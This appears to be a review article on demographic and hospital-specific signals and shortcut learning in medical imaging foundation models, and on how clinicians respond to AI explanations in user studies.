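Later studies found demographic signals in foundation models, large models trained for general use. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) reduced the vectors to a few dimensions and compared the groups with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of women and 45% of men score below some point on a principal component, and the gap is nowhere larger, the test statistic is 0.15. Ten of the 12 comparisons between sexes and racial groups showed a statistically significant difference. In a dataset this large, the size of the gap is more informative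 than the p-value.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared how well a linear probe and three radiologists predicted sex, age and race on 480 radiographs balanced by those attributes. The probe did better, but it had been trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training for the task.

### Whether the signal affects the predictions

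*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, sex and race in the vectors of disease models for chest radiographs, retinal images and skin images, and argued that this encoding leads to unequal performance. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured each step of that argument separately on 230,697 radiographs.

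For each of 24 patient attributes, they used linear regression to predict the vectors from the attribute and subtracted the prediction. They then trained a new linear classifier for each of ten chest findings on what was left. The drop in AUROC measures how much the classifiers depended on the attribute. The table gives averages over six models.

| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Drop in AUROC for chest findings |
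|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but mattered least. The drop was larger for attributes strongly associated with the finding, and the strength of this statistical association explained about half of the variation. This makes medical sense for heart failure, which often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

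A small drop in AUROC does not rule out harm to one group. Suppose the mean scores of ill and healthy patients are two standard deviations apart, and a model lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations in a group that makes up a fifth of all patients. If the disease is equally common in both groups and the cut-off is halfway between the original means, the model misses 24% of the ill patients in that group instead of 16%. The overall AUROC falls by only 0.0015, as much as the average drop for race in the table.

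Kim and colleagues measured performance within groups and found that the gap in AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.069, far more than the drop from removing race. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. The racial gap varied with how common each finding was in each group. These results are good evidence that erasing an attribute from the vectors does not make a model fair. They apply only to linear signals, because a small neural network could still predict sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (0.91) after the subtraction.

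An audit needs error rates for each group at the cut-off the clinic will use, in patients matched for age and disease. To find out whether a model's encoding of an attribute such as age causes a difference between groups, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing whether predictions become less fair as the encoding gets stronger. If the difference between old and young patients stays the same however strongly a model encodes age, the encoding is probably not the cause.

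### Training a network to ignore sex, race or view

Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, tried to keep such signals out of the vectors from the start. At each training step, their method picks a diagnosis and draws images with that diagnosis from different groups, such as men and women. To the usual classification loss it adds

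Σ E‖φ(xₖ) − φ(xₖ′)‖² − Σ H(φ(xₖ))

where φ(xₖ) is the vector of an image from group k, E is the average and H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the vectors are. The first term pulls the groups together. The second prevents the network from doing so by giving every image the same vector.

Rasal and colleagues then measured how far apart the diseased and healthy images lay along the first principal component:

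δ = (c₁ − c₀)²/(c_max − c_min)²

Here c₁ is the average score of images with the disease, c₀ is the average score of images with no finding, and the denominator is the squared range of the scores. For an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, δ in a DenseNet rose from 0.020 to 0.276 when the network was trained to ignore sex. The distance between the averages therefore grew from about 14% of the range to 53%, and the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.922.

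The method did not always help. For pleural effusion within MIMIC-CXR, no version of the method raised AUROC for two of the three network designs. For effusion in CheXpert, δ fell from 0.379 to 0.353 when an EfficientNet was trained to ignore the view. However, the method did help networks perform better on a collection they had not been trained on. A ResNet trained on CheXpert to detect effusion had an AUROC of 0.909 on MIMIC-CXR with ordinary training and 0.933 with training to ignore sex.

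The new loss may not account for all of this improvement, because the method also samples diagnoses and groups equally often, unlike ordinary training, and that alone might help. A network with a low δ can still detect the disease, since the ordinary DenseNet reached an AUROC of 0.871 with a δ of only 0.020. The plots of sex, race and view cover only the first component, so other components may still encode these attributes.

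### Shortcuts that nobody recorded

All these tests need a recorded attribute. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with purple ink before a biopsy, but datasets rarely record which photographs show ink. Models that place images and text in the same space can supply the missing labels automatically.

MONET, a model trained on 105,550 pairs of dermatology images and texts, scores how well a photograph matches a written concept. An audit used these scores to compare malignant and benign lesions in 71,242 skin images. Orange stickers were more common in images of benign lesions because dermatologists had mainly used them on children. Redness was associated with malignancy in images from a Barcelona hospital but with benign lesions in images from Vienna.

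A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.885 in Vienna and 0.707 in Barcelona. In one group of red lesions where it often failed, it called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. We would expect this if it had learned to associate redness with benign lesions, but something else about those lesions might have caused the errors.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, by Janizek and colleagues, combines automatic labels with the inside of the model. The method has four steps:

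1. A vision-language model calculates the cosine similarity between each image and each concept in a list of more than 20,000 common English words and medical terms.
2. The model under study processes the same images with a fixed prompt, such as a question about whether a lesion is malignant. For each concept, a regression with a penalty on large weights predicts the similarity scores from the model's activation vectors at the last token. This gives a regression concept vector.
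3. The method calculates how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant" rises along that vector and averages this over the images. Unlike a TCAV score, the average keeps the size of the effect.
4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and tests whether the average differs from zero. With 20,000 concepts, the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.0000025.

To check the method, Janizek and colleagues trained models on artificial images in which they controlled how closely features such as colour and shape predicted the label. In six of eight pairs of features, the ranking correlated well (above 0.6) with the effect of changing the feature. It failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom), so the method is unsuitable for finding a marker in the corner of a radiograph.

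In a harder test, a feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training data but positively correlated with it in the audit images. The method identified the true direction of the feature's effect in 92% of runs. A method that used only correlations between image labels and outputs, as MONET's audits do, identified it in 18%. This matters when a hospital audits a purchased model with its own images, because findings and shortcuts may be correlated differently there than in the training data.

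### Ink, faces and pacemaker wires

Janizek and colleagues applied the method to OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that answer questions about images. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt had made one version better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin but worse at recognising them on light skin. The concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among those that raised the probability of "malignant". The images that matched these two concepts most strongly showed blue or purple ink.

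Based on the ranking, the researchers expected ink to matter on dark skin with or without the solved examples, but on light skin only without them. They drew coloured dots on computer-generated pictures of skin, and the model responded as expected. Because they compared each picture with and without the dots, the result is strong evidence that the model uses the ink. To show that ink caused the change in accuracy, they would still need to remove the marks from real photographs and measure accuracy again.

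In another version of the model, "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of malignancy. The top images showed faces and scalps. Generated pictures of lesions on faces and scalps also got lower probabilities than pictures of lesions on plain skin. This test is weaker than the one with ink because the two sets of generated pictures may differ in more than body part.

For chest radiographs, one of the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal images was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, but they did not edit any radiographs to confirm it.

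### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a signature on every slide. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked for this signature in ten encoders, using 2,000 tissue patches from five centres and five types of cancer. A logistic probe on the vectors of the encoder Phikon-v2 identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. On a t-SNE map of these vectors, the patches clustered almost perfectly by centre.

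De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the centre didn't matter, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. This links the signature to errors, which the probe results alone could not show.

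The robustness index uses the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, dividing the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed later in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. Probes on 20 encoders identified the hospital each patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

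PathoROB uses a stricter robustness index:

RI = SO/(SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology but another hospital, and OS is the number with other biology but the same hospital. Suppose six of 11 neighbours share both, three share only the biology, one shares only the hospital and one shares neither. The old index is (6 + 3)/(6 + 1), or 1.29, and the new one is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If 60 neighbours shared both instead of six, the old index would drop to (60 + 3)/(60 + 1), or 1.03, while the new one would stay at 0.75. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the new index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 encoders.

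### How often the hospital outweighs the disease

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in this index. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides with and without cancer, more than half of the patches had no neighbour of either informative kind among their nearest 11, so they did not count. Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards until they have found five neighbours of each kind. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to them, the patch's margin is

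(d_OS − d_SO)/(d_OS + d_SO)

If a patch is at a distance of 0.3 from tissue from the same hospital and 0.2 from tissue with the same biology, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to tissue from the same hospital than to tissue with the same biology. The table gives results for Camelyon, and its middle columns show how accurately tumour and hospital can be predicted from a patch's nearest neighbours.

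| Encoder | Tumour | Hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (general images) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L recognises tumour almost as well as Virchow2, yet the hospital outweighs the biology for nearly every patch. Seven of the 20 pathology encoders had a negative median margin, meaning that the hospital outweighed the biology for at least half of the patches. The general encoder, which was not trained on tissue, did better than several of the pathology encoders. The hospital mattered less in two other collections, where one encoder had a negative median in the first and none did in the second. But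 in all three collections, every encoder had a negative average margin among its worst tenth of patches.

Grisi and colleagues then trained linear probes on datasets in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Encoders with higher median margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. So the hospital signature does the most harm when it is strong and the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

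The margin adds little to a simple hospital probe for ranking encoders, because the probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin. But the margin also identifies individual patches at risk, which a pathologist can then inspect.

### What a hospital can do about a shortcut

A hospital that has not yet chosen an encoder can exclude the fragile ones. Model size and the amount of training data are only rough guides to robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness, but Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that medium-sized pathology models withstood changes to the images at least as well as larger ones.

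Researchers can also exclude the affected images when a cue such as ink is rare, but this can create a shortcut if the exclusions depend on the diagnosis. Nicolson and colleagues created their shortcut for atelectasis this way, by removing patients who had the disease but no support device.

Rebalancing weakens the link between the cue and the label. Suppose one hospital supplies 800 cancer slides and 200 normal ones, and another supplies 200 cancer slides and 800 normal ones. Guessing from the hospital alone is right 80% of the time. Keeping 200 slides of each kind from each hospital reduces this to 50%, but discards 1,200 of the 2,000 slides. Giving the rarer combinations of hospital and label more weight in training avoids that loss. Adding varied examples can also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that foundation models were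 less affected by differences in stain and scanner when the training set included a small number of slides with varied staining.

Subtracting each hospital's average vector, the obvious correction, can also remove part of the difference between cancer and normal tissue when hospitals have different proportions of cancer, as in the example above. If one coordinate is 1 for cancer and 0 for normal tissue, its average is 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.2 at the second. After the subtraction, cancer slides score 0.2 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, while normal slides score −0.8 and −0.2. The smallest gap between a cancer slide and a normal slide therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

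More elaborate corrections have worked better, though not completely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that standardising stain colours and correcting the vectors together did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) adds a small network after the frozen encoder and trains it to prevent a classifier from identifying the hospital. This made the hospital much harder to predict without making disease predictions less accurate.

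Retraining the encoder has given the largest documented improvement. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv retrained ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They also clustered the Phikon-v2 vectors and compared the clusters with the hospital and cancer labels, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Retraining lowered the agreement with hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the agreement with cancer from 0.00 to 0.67, even though none of these hospitals had supplied images for the retraining.

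Performance on other tasks mostly improved too, so the retraining did not simply erase useful information. But the hospital signal still dominated in the older Phikon encoder, whose index rose only from 0.011 to 0.244 on Camelyon. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure errors on a clinical task at a new hospital.

If no correction works well enough, the hospital can restrict the model to the scanners, stains and patient groups on which it has passed a test. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to simulate stains with known, measurable properties and record how a model's performance changes. A laboratory could use such a test to set limits on staining, and repeat it with real slides when it changes its scanner or stain supplier.

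## What happens when clinicians use these tools

Researchers run user studies in which they give clinicians a tool and record what they decide, how much they rely on the tool and whether their accuracy changes. In most of these studies, clinicians see an explanation beside a prediction. A concept vector can also let them control the software, as in a search tool for pathologists.

### A slider that moves the query

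*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which searches past cases for tissue images that resemble a new one. A frozen network turns every image into a vector of 128 numbers. SMILY shows the 15 or so images whose vectors are closest to the new image's, with their diagnoses, and the pathologist compares them before deciding.

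The nearest images may be similar in a way that doesn't matter, for instance because they share inflammation when the pathologist cares about the glands. The sliders let the pathologist ask for more or less of a concept:

1. Two pathologists marked which concepts, such as fused glands, were present in each of 100 images.
2. Cai and colleagues used these labels to train a CAV for each concept.
3. When a user moves the slider to +0.5, SMILY adds half the CAV v to the query's vector q, so that q′ = q + 0.5v.
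4. SMILY then shows the nearest neighbours of q′ instead of those of q.

Suppose the six invented patients are the database, the query is at (3, 2) and the CAV for effusion is (1, 0). The three nearest patients are E, F and A, and only A has an effusion. Moving the slider to +2 shifts the query to (5, 2). The three nearest patients are now B, A and C, and all three have effusions. The network and the new image have not changed, and every result is still a past case from the database.

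Early users expected the opposite of "fused glands" to be separate glands, but the slider sometimes returned tissue with no glands. Cai and colleagues therefore switched to relative CAVs, which compare a concept with its opposite.

### Two evaluations with pathologists

The first evaluation tested whether the sliders worked as labeled. Cai and colleagues used four concepts, with ten query images for each. Two pathologists rated how strongly the concept appeared in the results, from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a slider. The average rating was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the slider increased the concept in 99% of cases.

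Another pathologist then tried to name each concept from the images alone. The pathologist identified most of them, but for fused glands also suggested three other concepts, two of them biologically related to gland fusion. The CAV had probably captured features that accompany fused glands in the examples.

In the second evaluation, 12 pathologists, with 1 to 20 years of experience, each assessed six prostate images that earlier pathologists had disagreed on. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional ranked grid of similar images for the other three.

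| Measure (scale of 1 to 7) | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would keep using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the differences in diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) and confidence (p = 0.7) were not. The accuracy result is inconclusive because each interface accounted for only 36 diagnoses. If about 70% of them were correct, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points. The study therefore shows that pathologists liked and trusted SMILY more, but not that the added trust was justified.

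The sliders may not fully explain the ratings, because SMILY also let users crop the query to one region or pick good results as new examples, and the conventional search had neither tool. The sliders do seem to have been quick to use. In the logs, a typical adjustment took 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for a round of picking examples.

### How pathologists tested the search

Cai and colleagues designed these tools to improve the results, but the pathologists also used them to investigate the algorithm. When SMILY returned unexpected images, the pathologists wondered whether the search had failed or had found something they had missed. They guessed which feature was responsible, removed it from the query, usually by cropping, and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that feature had probably caused them.

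The sliders were useful for borderline grades. Gland fusion helps separate grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer, so some pathologists moved the "fused glands" slider back and forth and used the past diagnoses that came up to judge where their own case lay. They also found faults in the CAV this way. At its maximum, the slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that looked like extremely fused glands.

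Adjusting the query with sliders risks confirmation bias. Pushing it towards fused glands tends to bring up more grade 4 cases whatever the patient has. Some pathologists were reassured when more matches fell in the category they expected, but their own adjustment could have caused part of that increase. One participant worried about this. It is safer to note the diagnoses of the original neighbours before moving a slider, and then to push the query towards the competing diagnosis as well.

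### Dermatologists name what changed

SMILY's sliders and the settings in the melanoma audit cover only a fixed list of concepts. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead asked dermatologists to describe whatever they saw. The study covered five skin-lesion classifiers, including two from smartphone apps.

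For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing how each was labeled or which classifier was involved. For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, where the dermatologists could still add new terms.

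Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's. But the dermatologists also noticed changes outside the lesion, in hair, skin texture, brown spots and the pinkness of the background. One app wrongly called a benign lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

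These counts don't rank the features by importance, because the dermatologists can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier. DeGrave and colleagues checked one feature directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, consistent with what the dermatologists had recorded. This is strong evidence that colour balance affects the classifiers, but the other features were not tested this way.

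The malignant versions also often had darker background skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the darker skin might reflect bias against dark skin, sensitivity to the camera, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require photographs that vary skin tone and lighting independently.

Agreement with dermatologists was a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. Of the five classifiers, the one that agreed with them most often about which version looked malignant was not the most accurate.

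### Tools for exploring a whole latent space

Other tools let users browse a latent space without writing code. Latent Space Explorer (Kwon, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) lets users interactively visualize latent spaces that combine several kinds of heart data. Alafrange and colleagues say it guides analysis within one field, and they designed LatentVerse to run the same tests on vectors from any model.

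A 2026 user study of a tool for inspecting latent-space vectors had three participants, two from genomics and proteomics and one from clinical machine learning. All three already analysed such vectors with their own Python scripts, so the study cannot show whether a practising clinician could use the tool. One participant gave the neutral score to all eight statements about the tool's value and clarity, and reported evaluating vectors "rarely or never".

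The other two participants gave 5 out of 5 for trust in their conclusions. One of them gave only 3 for being able to see the evidence behind those conclusions, and all three participants gave 3 for being able to trace a finding back to individual samples. The tracing scores matter because clinicians need to open the cases in a cluster to interpret it. One participant also couldn't tell whether the coloured groups were clusters the software had found or labels the user had supplied. Alafrange and colleagues have since added a way to export the individual samples, a panel that shows how the tool computed each result, and a clear distinction between clusters and labels.

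### Ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus

Explanations shown beside a prediction affect patients more directly. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. The participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed regions of training images that the model had matched to regions of the new image.

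The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant, and the effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7, so the explanations could have a useful benefit or do a small amount of harm.

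Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance separately from trust, with a quantity called the weight of advice:

(first estimate − revised estimate)/(first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220, and changes to 213, the weight given to the model's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65. This was the average weight when clinicians saw only the model's estimates. It was 0.71 when they also saw explanations, again not a significant change.

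High reliance on a model is good only if its estimates are accurate. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a clinician moves towards a model estimate that is more accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, or does not move towards a less accurate one. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 66% of responses without explanations and 69% with them.

The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Some of the explanations' effect may have come from changing how often clinicians copied the model. After seeing the explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. But a third clinician also improved by 7.1 days while still rarely agreeing with the model, so copying does not account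 for the whole effect.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error. Nothing recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, although a study of ten people could easily miss such a pattern. The task was unusual, since sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head, not by eye.

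### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* calls this the "white box paradox". Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effect in 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

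| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text helped the most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, and the text reinforced the mistake by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. Averaged over the 12 images, text still gave the largest gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. That ranking depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right only half the time and the effects stayed the same, people would lose 3.9 points with the text and 3.0 with the prediction alone.

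Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. AI predictions raised their accuracy substantially, and wrong predictions hardly lowered it. Xu and colleagues attribute the small effect of wrong predictions to the physicians' expertise. But without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. The comparison with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often on the same task, is better evidence for the role of expertise.

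For the physicians, the plain prediction brought the largest gain (about 26 points) and the text explanation the smallest (about 18), though this difference was not significant. When physicians saw the AI's answer before they had made their own diagnosis, a larger share were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 points with text explanations, but each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so this amounts to three or four people. Asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, since the order made no difference to final accuracy. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

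A confidence score can mislead in the same way. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes an experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 healthcare professionals. In the experiment, high scores increased trust but led participants to rely on the AI too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them slower and more cautious.

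### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

The most encouraging accuracy result comes from explanations in a dermatologist's own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI system that supported its diagnoses with text and marked regions increased dermatologists' confidence and trust. A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of AI without them. Both conditions included the AI's prediction, so this modest gain came from the explanations.

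Other studies found less benefit. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians cared more about the tool's explanations than its predictions. Accuracy rose by ten points among eight kidney clinicians, but they saw only ten cases and the change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.62). In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, users of a tool that recognises genetic syndromes from faces found its explanations useful, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

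Clinicians' experience may explain some of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also cites Prinster and colleagues, who found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. Examples may therefore have been a poor format for the explanations in the gestational age study.

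Researchers have also measured trust, the easier outcome, more often than reliance or safety. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance. In another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 24 of 33 studies reported a positive effect on trust. Only six studies examined safety, and two of those found a negative effect.

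### Should validation come first?

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thorough validation, on new cases from the same source and from elsewhere, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite this argument, and their results fit it. An accurate estimate reduced clinicians' error by 7.8 days, and adding the explanation reduced it by only another 1.4 days. A clinician who sees one explanation for one patient also has no good way to tell whether it is faithful to the model. Ghassemi also worked on the dermatology experiment, in which text made wrong answers more persuasive.

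The case for inspection is stronger when the user is an auditor. In the thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) distinguishes engineers who debug a model from clinicians who diagnose a patient, and judges each method by how useful it is for a particular task. An auditor can examine hundreds of images, hide the model's answers from the experts and repeat the test, with no patient waiting. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that developers use such audits to find faults before paying for a trial at several hospitals.

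Their own work shows how validation and auditing complement each other. All five skin classifiers performed poorly on a set of photographs that none of them had trained on. This was enough to advise against using them on such patients, but it did not explain why they failed. The audit suggested possible causes, such as colour balance, but could not confirm them for these photographs. The set was too small to train the image generators, so the audit used other collections.

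Audits can also miss problems. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not help people find spurious cues, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that earlier audits often missed severe faults. A model with a clean audit therefore still needs validation, and validators can use any suspicious findings to decide which cases to collect next.

### Labelling time, examples and responsibility

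Concept sliders need fairly little labelling. Cai and colleagues found that a CAV trained on 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one trained on all the labels. More labels of the same kind would therefore change the direction little, but the choice of examples still matters. To stop the fused glands slider from returning connective tissue, they suggest adding such lookalikes to the comparison set. This requires a pathologist who knows what the lookalikes are.

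An open-ended audit takes far more time. DeGrave and colleagues used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which made 960 pairs of images. At 30 minutes for every 20 pairs, each dermatologist needed about 24 hours, plus the time spent rejecting poor images. The ten image generators each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

Lack of access to a model can be a bigger obstacle than lack of time. DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several other skin classifiers because the developers declined to share their full models. A hospital that wants to inspect a product's latent space needs to secure access to the full model in the purchase contract.

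The law does not specify who should act on the findings of an inspection. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring clinical AI to explain its reasoning to users. The passage that Nicolson and colleagues quote is narrower. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the available tools, but being able to interpret an output does not give a clinician the power to correct the model.

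A pathologist who notices that a search tool keeps matching images on irrelevant tissue can crop that tissue out, but the next user will have the same problem. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, but the hospital can restrict or suspend its use. Before the tool is introduced, the hospital should therefore name a person to receive reports of such problems and have them checked on new cases. That person should be able to suspend the tool during the checks.
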